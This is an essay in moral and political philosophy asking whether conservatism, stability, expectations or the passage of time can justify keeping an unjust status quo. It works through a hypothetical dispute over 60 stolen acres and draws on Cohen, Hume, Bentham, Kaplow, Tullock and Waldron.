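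O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that judgments about Cohen's examples don't support Cohen's view over its rivals, and proposes an example that does. It compares two histories of the world, both without beginning or end. In one, a valuable object has always existed until it ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, the same object comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The object exists for equally long in both, and the person choosing between them will live alongside it all her life either way. Anyone who prefers the second history seems to think that there is something bad about the loss of an existing thing as such.

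Quigley accepts that the example isolates Cohen's idea, but he doubts that it explains much. Cohen claimed that every sane person is conservative to some degree, but it seems a sane person could be indifferent between the two histories.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Nebel suggests that preserving a thing is usually good for the thing itself. People matter for their own sakes, so others have reason to do what is good for them, and perhaps the same is true of works of art and ecosystems. He argues against Scheffler with the example of a distant planet that nobody can observe. If it is worth preserving, Scheffler's account can't explain why, because nobody is attached to the planet. But it is hard to believe that a painting has interests. Quigley remarks that many people happily eat factory-farmed pigs, which have a much better claim to matter for their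 own sakes.

Quigley himself relies on attachment. People become familiar with the things around them, come to depend on them, and suffer when they lose them, whether the thing is a painting or an eraser. People can also be attached to some things that have never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a slightly better one she has never thought about.

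This explains why people are conservative, but they might still do better to train themselves out of it. Quigley draws on Cohen's third idea to answer that people who are always looking for improvements, including a better husband or wife, will probably be less happy than people who can be content with what they have. He allows that people can overdo this. Treating familiar things as worth 1.2 times their real value might be reasonable, but three times is not.

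### Restoring what has gone

Conservatives often want to bring back things that have disappeared, which Cohen's view has trouble justifying. Nebel asked what Cohen should do if someone had recently destroyed or altered All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, for a tiny gain in value, and Cohen could restore it by pressing a button. It seems that a conservative should press it. But the old college no longer exists and the new one does, so Cohen's view favours the new one. Cohen himself considered this a shortcoming.

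Nebel's account doesn't clearly settle whether to restore something valuable that has been replaced, because the replacement may also matter for its own sake. He imagined the college turning into a record label for Christian rock, which makes restoration look easy to justify because the label seems so much worse. Quigley points out that the test has to be a replacement that is at least as good. On Quigley's account, people have reason to restore what they have lost because they remain attached to it, but that reason weakens as they get used to the replacement.

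Suppose that after the seizure, family A knocked down B's old farmhouse and built a handsome barn. On Cohen's view, there is special reason to keep the barn and none to rebuild the house. Quigley's view is more favorable to B because it counts B's grief for the house. But that grief fades as the people who remember the house die, while A's children grow fond of the barn. People become attached to what they possess, so A can improve its position by keeping B's family off the land. Attachment is therefore a poor guide to who should own something, even if it is a good reason to treat the thing with care.

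### Where value and injustice come together

Cohen's limit is easy to apply when a valuable thing can outlast the injustice that produced it. The Lascelles family built Harewood House, a beautiful eighteenth-century house in Yorkshire, with a fortune from West Indian sugar and slavery. Value conservatism gives a reason to keep the house, because demolishing it would destroy something beautiful without freeing anyone. It gives no reason to let the heirs keep the ticket money or to omit slavery from the guided tour.

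The case is harder when the injustice keeps the valuable thing going. In Tamil villages, higher castes expected men of the Paraiyar caste, whom they treated as untouchable, to beat the parai drum at funerals. The drumming takes skill, and compulsion was one reason each generation learned it. A value conservative could want the drumming to survive and the compulsion to end, and the two turned out to be compatible. Activists campaigned against forced drumming, and many performers have since taken up the parai as an art and a symbol of protest.

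Perhaps nobody would drum without compulsion. Ending the compulsion would then end the drumming, and the world would lose something of value. Cohen's limit allows for this loss, since injustice has no value of its own but a thing that depends on injustice may still have some. A conservative who wanted to keep the drumming regardless, however, would be asking the drummers to make the sacrifice. Cohen called conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things. People may make sacrifices for their own expensive tastes, but the drummers don't owe anyone their lives for the sake of a funeral custom.

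Sometimes an injustice helped produce what people admire. In 1851 a California militia drove the Ahwahneechee people from Yosemite Valley, and visitors later loved the valley partly because it looked untouched. Returning it to the Ahwahneechee would spoil that look for them. But the Ahwahneechee had kept the meadows open by regularly burning the undergrowth, and when the burning stopped, trees spread into them. The expulsion therefore failed even as conservation, and a conservative who knew the history would have had more reason to bring the inhabitants back than to keep them out.

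### McPherson on luck and the given

Cohen was a luck egalitarian, meaning he thought inequalities are unjust if they come from brute luck, such as being born poor or untalented, but not if they come from people's genuine choices. McPherson argues that this conflicts with Cohen's conservatism, because contingency is a large part of what a conservative is supposed to accept as given. He borrows the phrase "metaphysical crusade against contingency" from the philosopher David Wiggins, who had aimed it at Rawls. McPherson thinks a conservative should be a sufficientarian about economic justice, someone who cares that everyone has enough and not that everyone has the same.

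There is some tension here, but probably less than McPherson claims. Cohen can accept that one singer was born with a better voice than another and still deny that she should be richer because of it. Her voice is given, but people decide what to pay for it and how to tax her income. McPherson's point is stronger against egalitarians who resent the differences between people and would remove them if they could.

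The argument doesn't help A in any case, because B didn't lose its land through brute luck. If B could live decently on 10 acres, a sufficientarian might accept the distribution but could still object to the theft.

Value conservatism therefore gives the village a reason to protect some existing things, but not A's title. Suppose there is a fine old orchard on the 60 acres. The village has reason to keep it even if barley would be a little more useful, and it would be the same orchard if B owned it. A is also attached to the place. Quigley says that attachment to unjust laws is an indefensible kind of conservatism, but also that people suffer a morally significant harm when they lose what they are attached to, even if justice requires the loss. This may be a reason to let A keep visiting or to give it time to move, but not to let it keep the land.

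### Is it only a bias?

Psychologists have a less flattering explanation of why people are loyal to what exists. In the best-known experiments on status quo bias, published in 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave several hundred students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one experiment, described in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), students imagined that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In another version, much of the money was already in the moderate-risk company, and switching would cost next to nothing. An option was much more popular when it was the existing investment.

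Many other experiments with the same design have found the same pattern, at least in some kinds of situation. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) lists urban planning, electricity supply and university health plans among the areas where social scientists have observed it. According to Bostrom and Ord, researchers have also ruled out many other possible explanations, such as the cost of switching or the effort of thinking a choice through.

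Bostrom and Ord also report a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable service. Customers in each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price.

| | Chose their own current service | Chose what the other group had |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with reliable service | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Customers with unreliable service | 58.3% | 5.8% |

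Some of this may be sensible, since people arrange their homes around the service they have. But it is hard to believe that both groups were right about which service was better.

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for something because it preserves the status quo, and they are mainly interested in mistaken judgments that one option is better than another. In an experiment that gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, about 90 per cent declined to swap, but Bostrom and Ord say that the students may simply have become attached to their gifts, which needn't be irrational.

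Cohen could reply that the investment experiments don't bear on his view, because people don't value treasury bills for their own sake. That is a fair defence of preserving paintings. It is less help to someone defending a distribution of land or income, because A having 100 acres and B having 10 is more like an investment portfolio than a painting.

### Justifying the system

In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people are motivated to see their society as fair, even when it treats them badly. They called this system justification.

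The theory's most surprising claim is that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system more than those who benefit from it. Critics, including Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears, think the theory posits an unnecessary motive, because people in a low-status group may support a system in the hope that their group will rise within it.

Both sides accept that some disadvantaged people support such a system, but they disagree about why. That support adds to the reasons Mill gave for treating contentment as weak evidence. It doesn't show that a particular arrangement is unjust, and people who dislike an arrangement have motives too.

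### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to tell status quo bias from a good reason. Their example is a safe technology for making people more intelligent, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Most would say no. They then believe that a small change in either direction would make things worse, so human intelligence is already at the best level, at least among the levels nearby. Few possible levels can be like that, so this would be quite a coincidence. Anyone who believes it has to explain why it is true, and if she can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for her belief.

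Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to pass it:

- Evolution may have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Changing may cost too much, as it might if the United States went metric.
- The change may be too risky.
- The change may do no good to the people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do.

They think all four can be good answers to some questions, but not to theirs. For example, a sweet tooth was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now, and evolution selects for having descendants, not for being happy. The argument from inherited institutions is much like the first answer and has the same weakness, because an institution can survive by serving the powerful.

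Bostrom and Ord added a second test, the double reversal test, mainly to answer people who oppose a change because of the burdens of change or the interests of existing people. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Most people would want the therapy, which keeps intelligence where it is. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they ever were if nobody does anything. Almost nobody would want to add fresh poison to prevent this. So they prefer the higher level to the old one, and the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

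Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord's original test needs modifying, that they missed a way to pass it, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought. As they state it, the test needs something that can go up or down by degrees, such as a tax rate, so it is much less useful for a question like whether to have a king.

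Nebel accepts that people have status quo bias but denies that it is always irrational. He defines it as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, which leaves open whether the preference is justified. Many economists hold that preferences are rational if they would survive full information and clear thinking. Nebel argues that status quo bias often would, since people show it even when they know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. Economists could add that an ideally rational person ignores what the status quo is, but that would assume what they need to prove.

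Nebel's positive argument is close to Cohen's. If there is reason to favour existing things of value, someone who prefers an old building to a slightly better new one may be responding to that reason. She wouldn't have that reason if the old building had never existed. She passes the reversal test because she can say why the status quo is special. But this justifies preferring the status quo only when it contains something valuable to keep.

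In the valley, the variable is the number of acres that A holds. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to move an acre from A to B but does not think it would be good to move one from B to A.

The defender then has to explain why the best division of the 110 acres is the one at which A's grandparents happened to stop taking land. Bostrom and Ord say that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, so it helps to ask about one acre rather than all 60. Someone who favours 40 acres for A and 70 for B has to pass the test too, but she can answer that the families held those amounts before the seizure.

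Bostrom and Ord apply their tests only to judgments about consequences, so A could reply that it doesn't matter which division is best, because the land belongs to A. That is the right kind of reply, and it would succeed if A had acquired the land honestly.

The double reversal test shows the same thing. Suppose a river marks the boundary between the two farms, and a flood moves it so that B's 10 acres end up on A's side and become A's under local custom. The village compensates B with 10 acres of A's other land, so the families still have 100 and 10. Years later the river moves back, and B has 20 acres. Almost nobody would want to undo the gain in the poison case, but here A would want its 10 acres back. If A's title were good, it would have a reasonable claim, since the village was compensating B for a loss that is now over. But if those 10 acres are among the 60 that A's family stole,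 the village has no reason to return them, and it had no good reason to wait for a flood before giving them to B.

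## Stability, coordination and the costs of transition

Someone could agree that family A has no good claim to the 60 acres, even from custom or attachment, and still want to leave the fences alone. If the village moves one fence, other families may start to worry about theirs, and people who don't know what they will own next year plant fewer trees and buy more guns. This defence requires the present arrangement to be settled, but not wise or beautiful.

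### Hume's convention

The classic version comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that possessions, unlike bodily abilities, are as useful to a thief as to their owner, and that there are never enough to go round. He thought that people who grab possessions from one another can't live together. With experience, each person notices that he does better by leaving other people's things alone, provided they do the same for him.

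Hume compared the convention, which requires no promises, to two men who row a boat together by a kind of agreement. It grows slowly, as people repeatedly find out what happens when they break it.

For example, suppose A and B both want a field worth 60 to whoever gets it. Each can claim it or give way. If both claim it, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning. Each also loses 50 from fighting, win or lose. An even chance of 60 is worth 30, so each expects to lose 20 overall. If neither claims the field, it lies idle.

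| | B claims | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A claims | A −20, B −20 | A 60, B 0 |
| A gives way | A 0, B 60 | A 0, B 0 |

Each wants to claim the field if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will claim it. Without a rule, they have to guess. If both guess in the same way, and neither can do better by changing how often he claims, each claims three times out of four. They fight more than half the time, and on average each gains nothing, because his losses from fighting cancel his gains from the field.

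Now suppose everyone follows the rule "the possessor keeps it". The possessor claims because he expects the other to give way, and the other gives way because he expects a fight if he doesn't. Neither can gain by breaking the rule on his own, so the rule is stable. But "the dispossessed gets it back" is stable for the same reasons, with the roles reversed, and "the taller one gets it" would work too. People in this game therefore have a strong reason to have a settled rule, but no reason to prefer the one that favours whoever has the field now.

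In *Of the Rules Which Determine Property*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume says that people forming a society for the first time would naturally let everyone keep what he already has. They would accept this rule easily because people hate to part with what they are used to and can live without what they have never had, an observation that Kahneman and his colleagues would test in experiments with mugs 250 years later. But Hume thought the rule was useful only at the start. If people always followed it, he wrote, "restitution would be excluded, and every injustice would be authorized and rewarded".

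The game leaves out how people come to possess things. Suppose seizing the field at night, while B is asleep, lowers A's payoff by 10. If the rule lets the possessor keep the field, A gains 50. If the rule returns it to the dispossessed, A loses 10 and has no reason to seize it. So a rule that protects every possessor brings back some of the violence it was meant to end, because people start fighting to become the possessor.

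Possession does have one advantage, which is that anyone can see who is in the field. People can apply the other rule only if they know who took it from whom. Hume rejected giving each thing to the person it suits best because people would never stop arguing about who that was. A theft that nobody remembers clearly could cause the same problem, but the whole valley knows how A got the 60 acres.

Hume also gives an example of a just act that does harm when considered alone. A good man restores a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot". The public would be better off if he kept it, but everybody gains from a general practice of respecting property. The man is giving a fortune back, though people often cite this passage against upsetting property for the sake of justice. For Hume, stability means that people can rely on the rules of property, and those rules may require someone who has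 a fortune to return it.

Changing from one stable rule to another is still dangerous. If A still believes that possessors keep their land while B now believes that the dispossessed get theirs back, both will claim the land and both will lose. This is a good argument against changing the rules casually, and for announcing any change clearly and setting a date for it. With the numbers above, A does better to give way once it thinks the chance that B will stand firm is more than three in four. A court that has always been reliable can create that belief quickly.

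### Bentham on security

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, put expectations at the centre of his theory of property. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he calls security the principal object of the laws and the distinguishing mark of civilization. Under a system of law, someone who has bought a deer can leave it in the shed overnight and still expect to eat it, while a hunter without laws can expect to eat the deer he has killed only as long as he can guard it.

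Bentham listed four evils that come from attacks on property. People go without the thing, they suffer from losing it, they fear losing what they have left, and they stop working hard because they may not keep the results. The last two spread beyond the victim, so he thought an attack on one person's property could damage a whole country. He also thought such attacks could become a habit. In the *Principles of the Civil Code*, he wrote that the Romans got so used to violating property that they "knew not where to stop", and that the demand for new divisions of land helped bring on general confiscations.

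That worry is fair when redistribution has no clear limit, but returning stolen land has one, because the village can stop once B has its 60 acres back. Bentham's list also describes what happened to B fairly well. The law had led B's grandparents to count on their land, A's grandparents took it, and every family in the valley learned that a title was worth only as much as its owner's ability to defend it. Leaving the theft uncorrected may reinforce that lesson as much as correcting it would frighten A's neighbours.

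Still, Bentham valued predictability, and even the victims of an unjust order have reason to care about it. A serf who owes his lord three days' work a week is better off than one who owes whatever work the lord demands each morning, because he can plan the other days. Reformers who leave people uncertain for years about what to expect can take away this ability to plan before they deliver anything better.

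Bentham's principle allows more change than it may seem to. He thought laws should conform to what people generally expect, so he wanted laws to exist before those expectations formed. A legislator can therefore make changes by shaping what people will expect in the future. To reduce inequality without upsetting anyone's plans, Bentham recommended acting when owners die. In the valley, A's present members would farm the 60 acres for the rest of their lives, and their children would learn now that the land will go to B. The weakness of this proposal is that B's older members would probably die before B received the land.

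### Expectations formed under unjust rules

Philosophers and lawyers now discuss the problem in terms of legitimate expectations, which are expectations that people form under existing rules and that others owe some respect. The difficulty is whether an unjust rule can create legitimate expectations.

One view is that an unjust status quo can't be a defensible moral baseline. Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, calls this the justice-based account and traces it partly to Allen Buchanan's reading of Rawls. On that reading, expectations are legitimate only if they come from just institutions, so everybody's expectations would immediately lose their legitimacy if economists discovered that another system would do more for the worst off. The account also implies, implausibly, that nobody has ever had a legitimate expectation, not even a nurse who expects her wages on Friday, because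 no country has ever had fully just institutions.

Brown thinks people's expectations of a public body are legitimate if that body had taken on the relevant decisions and was responsible for leading people to expect something, even if what they expect is unjust or unlawful. He cites a case from Trafford, in the north of England, where the council's rules normally stopped people from using its care payments to employ a relative who lived with them. A woman asked whether she could pay her son, got no clear answer, and went ahead. The council knew by mid-2012 but did nothing for a year, then gave her four weeks' notice. The ombudsman found that she and her son had a legitimate expectation, although the payments broke the rules.

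Suppose the village registered the 60 acres in A's name for two generations, collected taxes on them and gave A permission to build a barn there. By Brown's standard A may well have a legitimate expectation. But the village created that expectation by misleading A, and B had no part in it. If someone has to compensate A for the barn, it should be the village, and B shouldn't have to wait for its land while A and the village settle the compensation.

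Brown's principle is also quite weak. It gives public bodies a prima facie duty to fulfil legitimate expectations, one that other reasons, including justice, can outweigh. He suggests that a body that has to disappoint people might owe them compensation, a lesser remedy, priority for some other benefit, an apology, or simply a prompt warning so that they can change their plans. He doesn't settle which of these is due, but none requires the old arrangement to stay.

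Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, gives expectations a bigger role. He argues that when states have sanctioned and stabilised expectations over a long time, nobody correcting a historical injustice may disregard them. He therefore prefers compensation that takes account of how people live now to simply returning territory. His argument draws on Jeremy Waldron's view that changed circumstances can make an unjust holding just, which needs separate treatment. If the argument rests on expectations alone, the problem is that both sides have them. An article listed on PhilArchive argues against putting settlers' expectations ahead of those of the people they dispossessed, and it is hard to see why state sanction should give the settlers' expectations more weight, since the state usually sanctioned them because it was on the settlers' side.

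The same problem comes up with climate policy, because people in rich countries expect to keep emitting far more greenhouse gas than their just share. Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha (2011) argue that this expectation is reasonable as a prediction and, on certain assumptions, politically legitimate. But according to Brown, they also think a legitimate government may lawfully cut people's emissions without wronging them. A family that bought a house forty miles from work can ask for a bus service and a few years to adjust, but not for permanently cheap petrol.

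More sceptical philosophers want to drop the appeal to legitimate expectations, as the title of Fergus Green's *Legal Transitions without Legitimate Expectations* (2020) suggests. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, calls arguments from expectations circular. If governments usually compensate people who lose from a reform, people can reasonably expect compensation, and if governments usually don't, they can't. A government therefore can't use these expectations to decide which practice to adopt.

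Kaplow is right about choosing a practice for the long run. But A borrowed money for its barn under the old practice, and would still owe it if a better practice began tomorrow. Kaplow recognises the question of how to move to a better transition policy but leaves it aside.

Unjust rules can create expectations that deserve some respect, and respecting them mostly means giving notice that the rules may change. If A has just planted an orchard, it can also reasonably ask for the first few crops or the cost of the trees. On Brown's account, a warning prevents new claims from arising, because a public body that has taken reasonable steps to warn people isn't responsible for expectations they still hold. A village that can't return the land this year should therefore write "title under review" in the register today.

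### Kaplow and the flood plain

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Kaplow compared changes in the law with other kinds of uncertainty. A shopkeeper doesn't know whether a rival will open next door, whether tastes will change or whether parliament will change the tax on tobacco. Governments usually leave the first two risks to shopkeepers, investors and insurers. Kaplow argued that it is generally more efficient to leave the third to them as well.

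His later article explains why with an example. If the government paid for every house that a flood destroyed, people would build too many houses on flood plains. Similarly, if it compensates everyone who loses by a reform, people will invest too much in things that a good government would eventually reform. Delay and grandfathering (letting existing holders continue under the old rule) also weaken the incentive to anticipate reform. Kaplow points out that an endless delay would be ideal for a bad reform and absurd for a valuable one.

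This argument is strong when applied to unjust holdings. If A knows that the village may return the 60 acres and won't pay for buildings on them, A will put its next barn on its own 40 acres. But Kaplow's analysis assumes that people can foresee how governments will behave, and much of it assumes that the reforms are good. Large companies can also spread their risks among thousands of shareholders, which a farming family can't do.

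Kaplow separates losses that a reform causes by accident from losses that are its purpose. If a government raises taxes on the rich to redistribute income, he says, compensating them for it would be "nonsensical". Returning the land is meant to leave A without the 60 acres, so paying A their full value would defeat much of the purpose. Losing the barn would be an accidental loss, because nobody wants to return the land in order to deprive A of a barn.

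*On optimal legal change, past behavior, and grandfathering* gives another reason why some exemptions for existing holders are sensible. Suppose a filter that costs 6 prevents 90 units of harm from a factory's smoke, and a new model that costs 8 prevents 95. A new factory should buy the new model, because it prevents 5 more units of harm for 2 more in cost. A factory that already has the old filter would pay the full 8 for the same 5 units, so it should wait until the old filter wears out. Waiting saves real resources, whereas A's loss of land is mainly a transfer, since the valley has just as many acres afterwards.

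### Tullock's trap

The hardest cases for reformers involve people who bought an unfair privilege at full price. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Gordon Tullock (1975) used such purchases to explain why many government programmes designed to help an industry don't seem to make anyone in it better off.

His main illustration, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*, was the taxi medallion, a permit that a city issues in limited numbers. Suppose the shortage of taxis lets each medallion holder earn an extra $10,000 a year from passengers, and investors want a 5 per cent return. The medallion is then worth $200,000. Someone who got it free when the scheme began can sell it for that amount, but the driver who buys it earns only the 5 per cent he could have earned elsewhere. Passengers still pay too much after the sale. If the city then abolishes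 medallions, the driver loses $200,000, while the original holder keeps his gain.

The same thing happens in the valley if A sells the 60 acres to an outsider, C, for the full market price. C never stole anything, and returning the land would ruin C while A keeps the money.

The trap makes abolition painful, but it is no reason to keep the overcharge. The city could buy out the drivers. Suppose the shortage costs passengers $13,000 a year per taxi, of which $10,000 goes to the driver and $3,000 is the loss from journeys they don't make. The city could borrow $200,000 per taxi at 5 per cent to compensate the driver, and charge passengers the $10,000 annual interest. Passengers would be $3,000 a year better off, but they would be paying for ever to be rid of a charge that nobody should have imposed on them, much as B would if it bought its own land.

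Full compensation may also give drivers more than they paid for. Suppose buyers had always thought there was a 5 per cent chance each year that the city would abolish medallions without compensation. They would have wanted a return of about 10 per cent, and the medallion would have cost only $100,000. If the city pays $200,000 on abolition, it gives them a windfall. Kaplow's and Tullock's views are compatible here, because a buyer who got a discount for the risk has already received part of his compensation.

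The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber* reports that New York taxi medallions reached $1.2 million each. Most of the recent owners had bought theirs. Ride-hailing companies then drove fares down and medallion prices collapsed, leaving many drivers with enormous debts. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee smaller, restructured loans for them without bringing back the old monopoly. That seems the right kind of response to people in C's position.

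### What a year's delay costs

Reform imposes some burdens no matter who was in the right. Surveyors have to redraw boundaries, farmers have to learn to work unfamiliar soil, and courts have to hear disputes. These burdens come once, while the injustice continues, and that difference should largely determine how much they count.

Suppose an injustice costs its victims 4 a year for ever and the village discounts the future at 4 per cent a year. Their losses have a present value of 100, because a fund of 100 earning 4 per cent would pay out 4 a year for ever. A reform that ends the injustice for a one-off cost of 60 is therefore worth paying for, with a net gain of 40.

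If the village waits a year, it keeps the 60 and earns 2.4 on it, but the victims lose another 4, a net loss of 1.6. The calculation is the same every year, so a reform that will always cost 60 should happen either immediately or not at all. In this case it should happen immediately.

Waiting can be better if it makes the reform cheaper. Suppose five years' notice would cut the cost from 60 to 40, because people would have time to train for other work and let old equipment wear out. In today's terms, five more years of the injustice would do about 18 worth of harm and the later reform would cost about 33, for a total of 51, which is less than the 60 for reforming now. If notice cut the cost only to 55, the total would be 63, and the village should reform at once.

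Waiting can also make the reform more expensive. If A keeps building on the land and the cost of moving grows by 5 per cent a year, that cost will pass 100 in the eleventh year. From then on, the same calculation favours leaving the injustice in place permanently. Delay therefore lets holders of unjust advantages keep enjoying them while making them harder to remove. The note in the register also helps limit this building, because lenders won't lend much for a barn on land that may soon belong to someone else.

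These sums count an injustice like any other loss. Many people think a loss matters more when somebody inflicts it wrongfully, and they should use a higher figure than 4. The sums also add up losses that fall on different people. The victims lose the 4 a year, and if they must also bear the 60, they may reasonably refuse a reform that is good for the valley as a whole.

### Costs that are really threats

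So far the transition cost of 60 has not depended on what A chooses to do. Now suppose that only 25 of it goes on surveyors, drains and retraining. The other 35 is the damage the valley will suffer if A loses the land and carries out its threat to wreck the pumps that keep the lower fields dry.

G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, has an argument that fits this case closely. He imagines someone reasoning about a kidnapping:

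- Children should be with their parents.
- Unless the parents pay him, this kidnapper won't return their child.
- So the parents should pay.

A family friend could soundly advise the parents of a kidnapped child to pay the ransom because the kidnapper won't return the child otherwise. Paying may encourage other kidnappers, but so much is at stake that it is often right to pay. If the kidnapper gives the parents the same argument, its premises are just as true, but he disgraces himself by using it because he is the one refusing to return the child without payment. Anybody can ask him why he doesn't just return the child, and he has no decent answer.

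A's case against giving up the land has the same form. The valley ought to keep its pumps, it will lose them if B gets the land back, so B shouldn't get the land back. A neighbour may make this argument with regret, but when A makes it, B can reply that A should leave the pumps alone.

Cohen generalised the point into what he called the interpersonal test. A policy has a comprehensive justification only if any member of society could offer the argument for it to any other. Most policies rest partly on predictions about how certain people will behave, and those people must be able to justify behaving that way. His target was the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders said that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen accepted these claims for the sake of argument, but asked how a rich person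 could make this case to a poor one without having to explain why he would work less at 60 per cent.

Cohen accepted that withholding labour differs greatly from withholding a hostage. People are normally free to work less, and a surgeon who wants more time with her children has a good answer to his question. If A responds to the loss of its land by moving to the city with its savings, the valley will be poorer, but A may have every right to go. Wrecking the pumps is much closer to kidnapping. The test requires A to justify either act, and A may be able to justify leaving.

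A village council that has to decide what to do still can't ignore the pumps, because if they stop, people who had no part in the quarrel will lose their crops. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, notes in discussing Cohen's argument that giving in to threats can be prudent, even as a general policy, without being just. Cohen similarly remarked that laws against crime have no comprehensive justification, since they exist only because of what criminals do, but that this is no reason to repeal them. Likewise, the council may be right to postpone the return of the land but wrong to tell B that justice requires the delay.

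The council also should not count the full 35 of threatened damage as a cost of reform. If guards could protect the pumps for 10, the threat adds only 10. If there is only a one in four chance that A would flood its neighbours, and its own remaining 40 acres with them, the expected damage is about 9. Counting every threat in full would also reward bigger threats. With 25 of ordinary costs and an injustice worth 100, A would only have to raise its threat from 35 to 80 to make the reform look like a mistake.

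Whether A would go through with it depends partly on what the council has done before. In Hume's game, fighting for the field is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a one in four chance of backing down. Each time the council gives in, A has more reason to expect it to give in again. Political leaders have sometimes had to give in anyway to avoid a war, and a valley may have to do the same to save a harvest. If the council hires guards instead, it can deduct their wages from whatever it owes A for the barn.

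## Whether an unjust holding can become just with time

The calculations about delay were based on the assumption that the victims would keep losing the same amount forever. But an injustice might end without anyone correcting it, if the facts that made it unjust change. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued for this possibility in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) and called it supersession. If he is right, family A could one day hold some of the 60 acres justly without ever having paid for them.

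### The waterholes

Waldron imagines a plain where several groups each have a waterhole and there is plenty of water for everyone. Group G may keep group F away from G's waterhole, because F has its own. Then one year every waterhole in the east dries up except G's. G acquired its waterhole honestly, but it may no longer keep F out, because F's members now have nowhere else to drink.

In another version of the case, F's members force their way into G's waterhole during the years of plenty, out of greed, and refuse to share their own. This is unjust, and G is entitled to make them leave. If the same drought then comes with F still there, justice would require G to let F drink at its waterhole, so F's presence is no longer unjust.

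The argument has four steps:

1. What people may keep from others depends partly on circumstances, such as how much there is and who needs it.
2. So whether it is unjust to intrude on someone's holding also depends on circumstances.
3. Circumstances can change after an intrusion.
4. So it can be unjust to intrude and later not unjust to stay.

Anyone who rejects the first step must accept that a just title holds no matter what, even if the neighbours die of thirst, and few people believe that. Even Nozick, one of the strongest defenders of historical titles, thought that the owner of the last waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes.

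However, the drought justifies F in taking only the water F needs. In Waldron's story, F took a share. If F had driven G away and kept all the water, the drought would entitle F only to a share.

Waldron adds a version in which the invasion itself strands F. If F's members had stayed at home, they could have walked west to another waterhole when theirs dried up, but from G's waterhole the journey is too long. Waldron grants for the sake of argument that the invaders don't deserve any water, but points out that their small children have done nothing wrong and would die on the way. He concludes that G must share, at least until F can move.

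### What the thesis leaves alone

*Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron 2004) holds that the passage of time does not by itself supersede an injustice, although people often take supersession to mean that time heals wrongs. The drought arrives in a single year, and a wrong could last for centuries without any relevant change. Time can also make an injustice worse, as it would if B's family grew while its 10 acres stayed the same.

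The thesis doesn't imply that present holders deserve what they have either. F's children have a claim to water because they are thirsty, as would anyone else stuck there. The thesis also doesn't cancel all the claims of the victims' descendants. If they are poor today, they can object to today's distribution without mentioning the past. Waldron also thinks people may owe them apologies, remembrance and at least symbolic compensation.

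He made two other arguments that weaken old claims. The abstract of legal scholar Douglas Sanderson's paper "Against Supercession", reprinted on the blog Turtle Talk in 2011, lists both. One is that nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice, so nobody knows how to put the victims where they would have been. B's grandfather might have sold the land or lost it at cards. But this makes it harder to say how much money B is owed, not whose land it is. It would be odd to let A keep the land because A's own seizure prevented anyone from finding out what B would have done with it.

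The other argument is that entitlements fade. Waldron bases property largely on the part a thing plays in someone's life. After decades without the land, B has found another way to live, so it can't plausibly say the land is still at the centre of its life. A, meanwhile, has built its life there. Waldron admits this may sound harsh. Like other arguments from attachment, it favours A for having kept B off the land, so it is much weaker than the argument from drought.

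### New Zealand, Israel and the Palestinians

Waldron's ancestors settled in New Zealand's South Island, and he says he is sure his background affects his views. He doesn't play down how settlers got the land. The Waitangi Tribunal, which the government set up in 1975 to hear Maori grievances, found that the Crown had acted unconscionably when it bought 34 million acres from the Ngai Tahu tribe for just over £14,750. The purchase left the tribe with 35,000 acres.

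Waldron argues that conditions have since changed too much to simply restore the old titles. The population is about twenty times larger than in 1840. Farming has transformed what the land can produce, and most New Zealanders, Maori included, live in cities. Millions of people of European descent have no other country that would take them. He thinks it unbelievable that justice requires the same division of resources now as it did before these changes.

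That is a good argument against giving one tribe exclusive control of most of the South Island, but a much worse one for leaving the tribe with about a thousandth of what it sold. If, as a very crude estimate, a twentyfold rise in population cut the tribe's fair share to a twentieth of 34 million acres, that share would still be 1.7 million acres, nearly fifty times what the tribe kept. Waldron didn't claim to be certain that the injustice had been superseded. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron showed only that supersession is possible, and that it isn't clear that colonisation in Australia meets the conditions for it.

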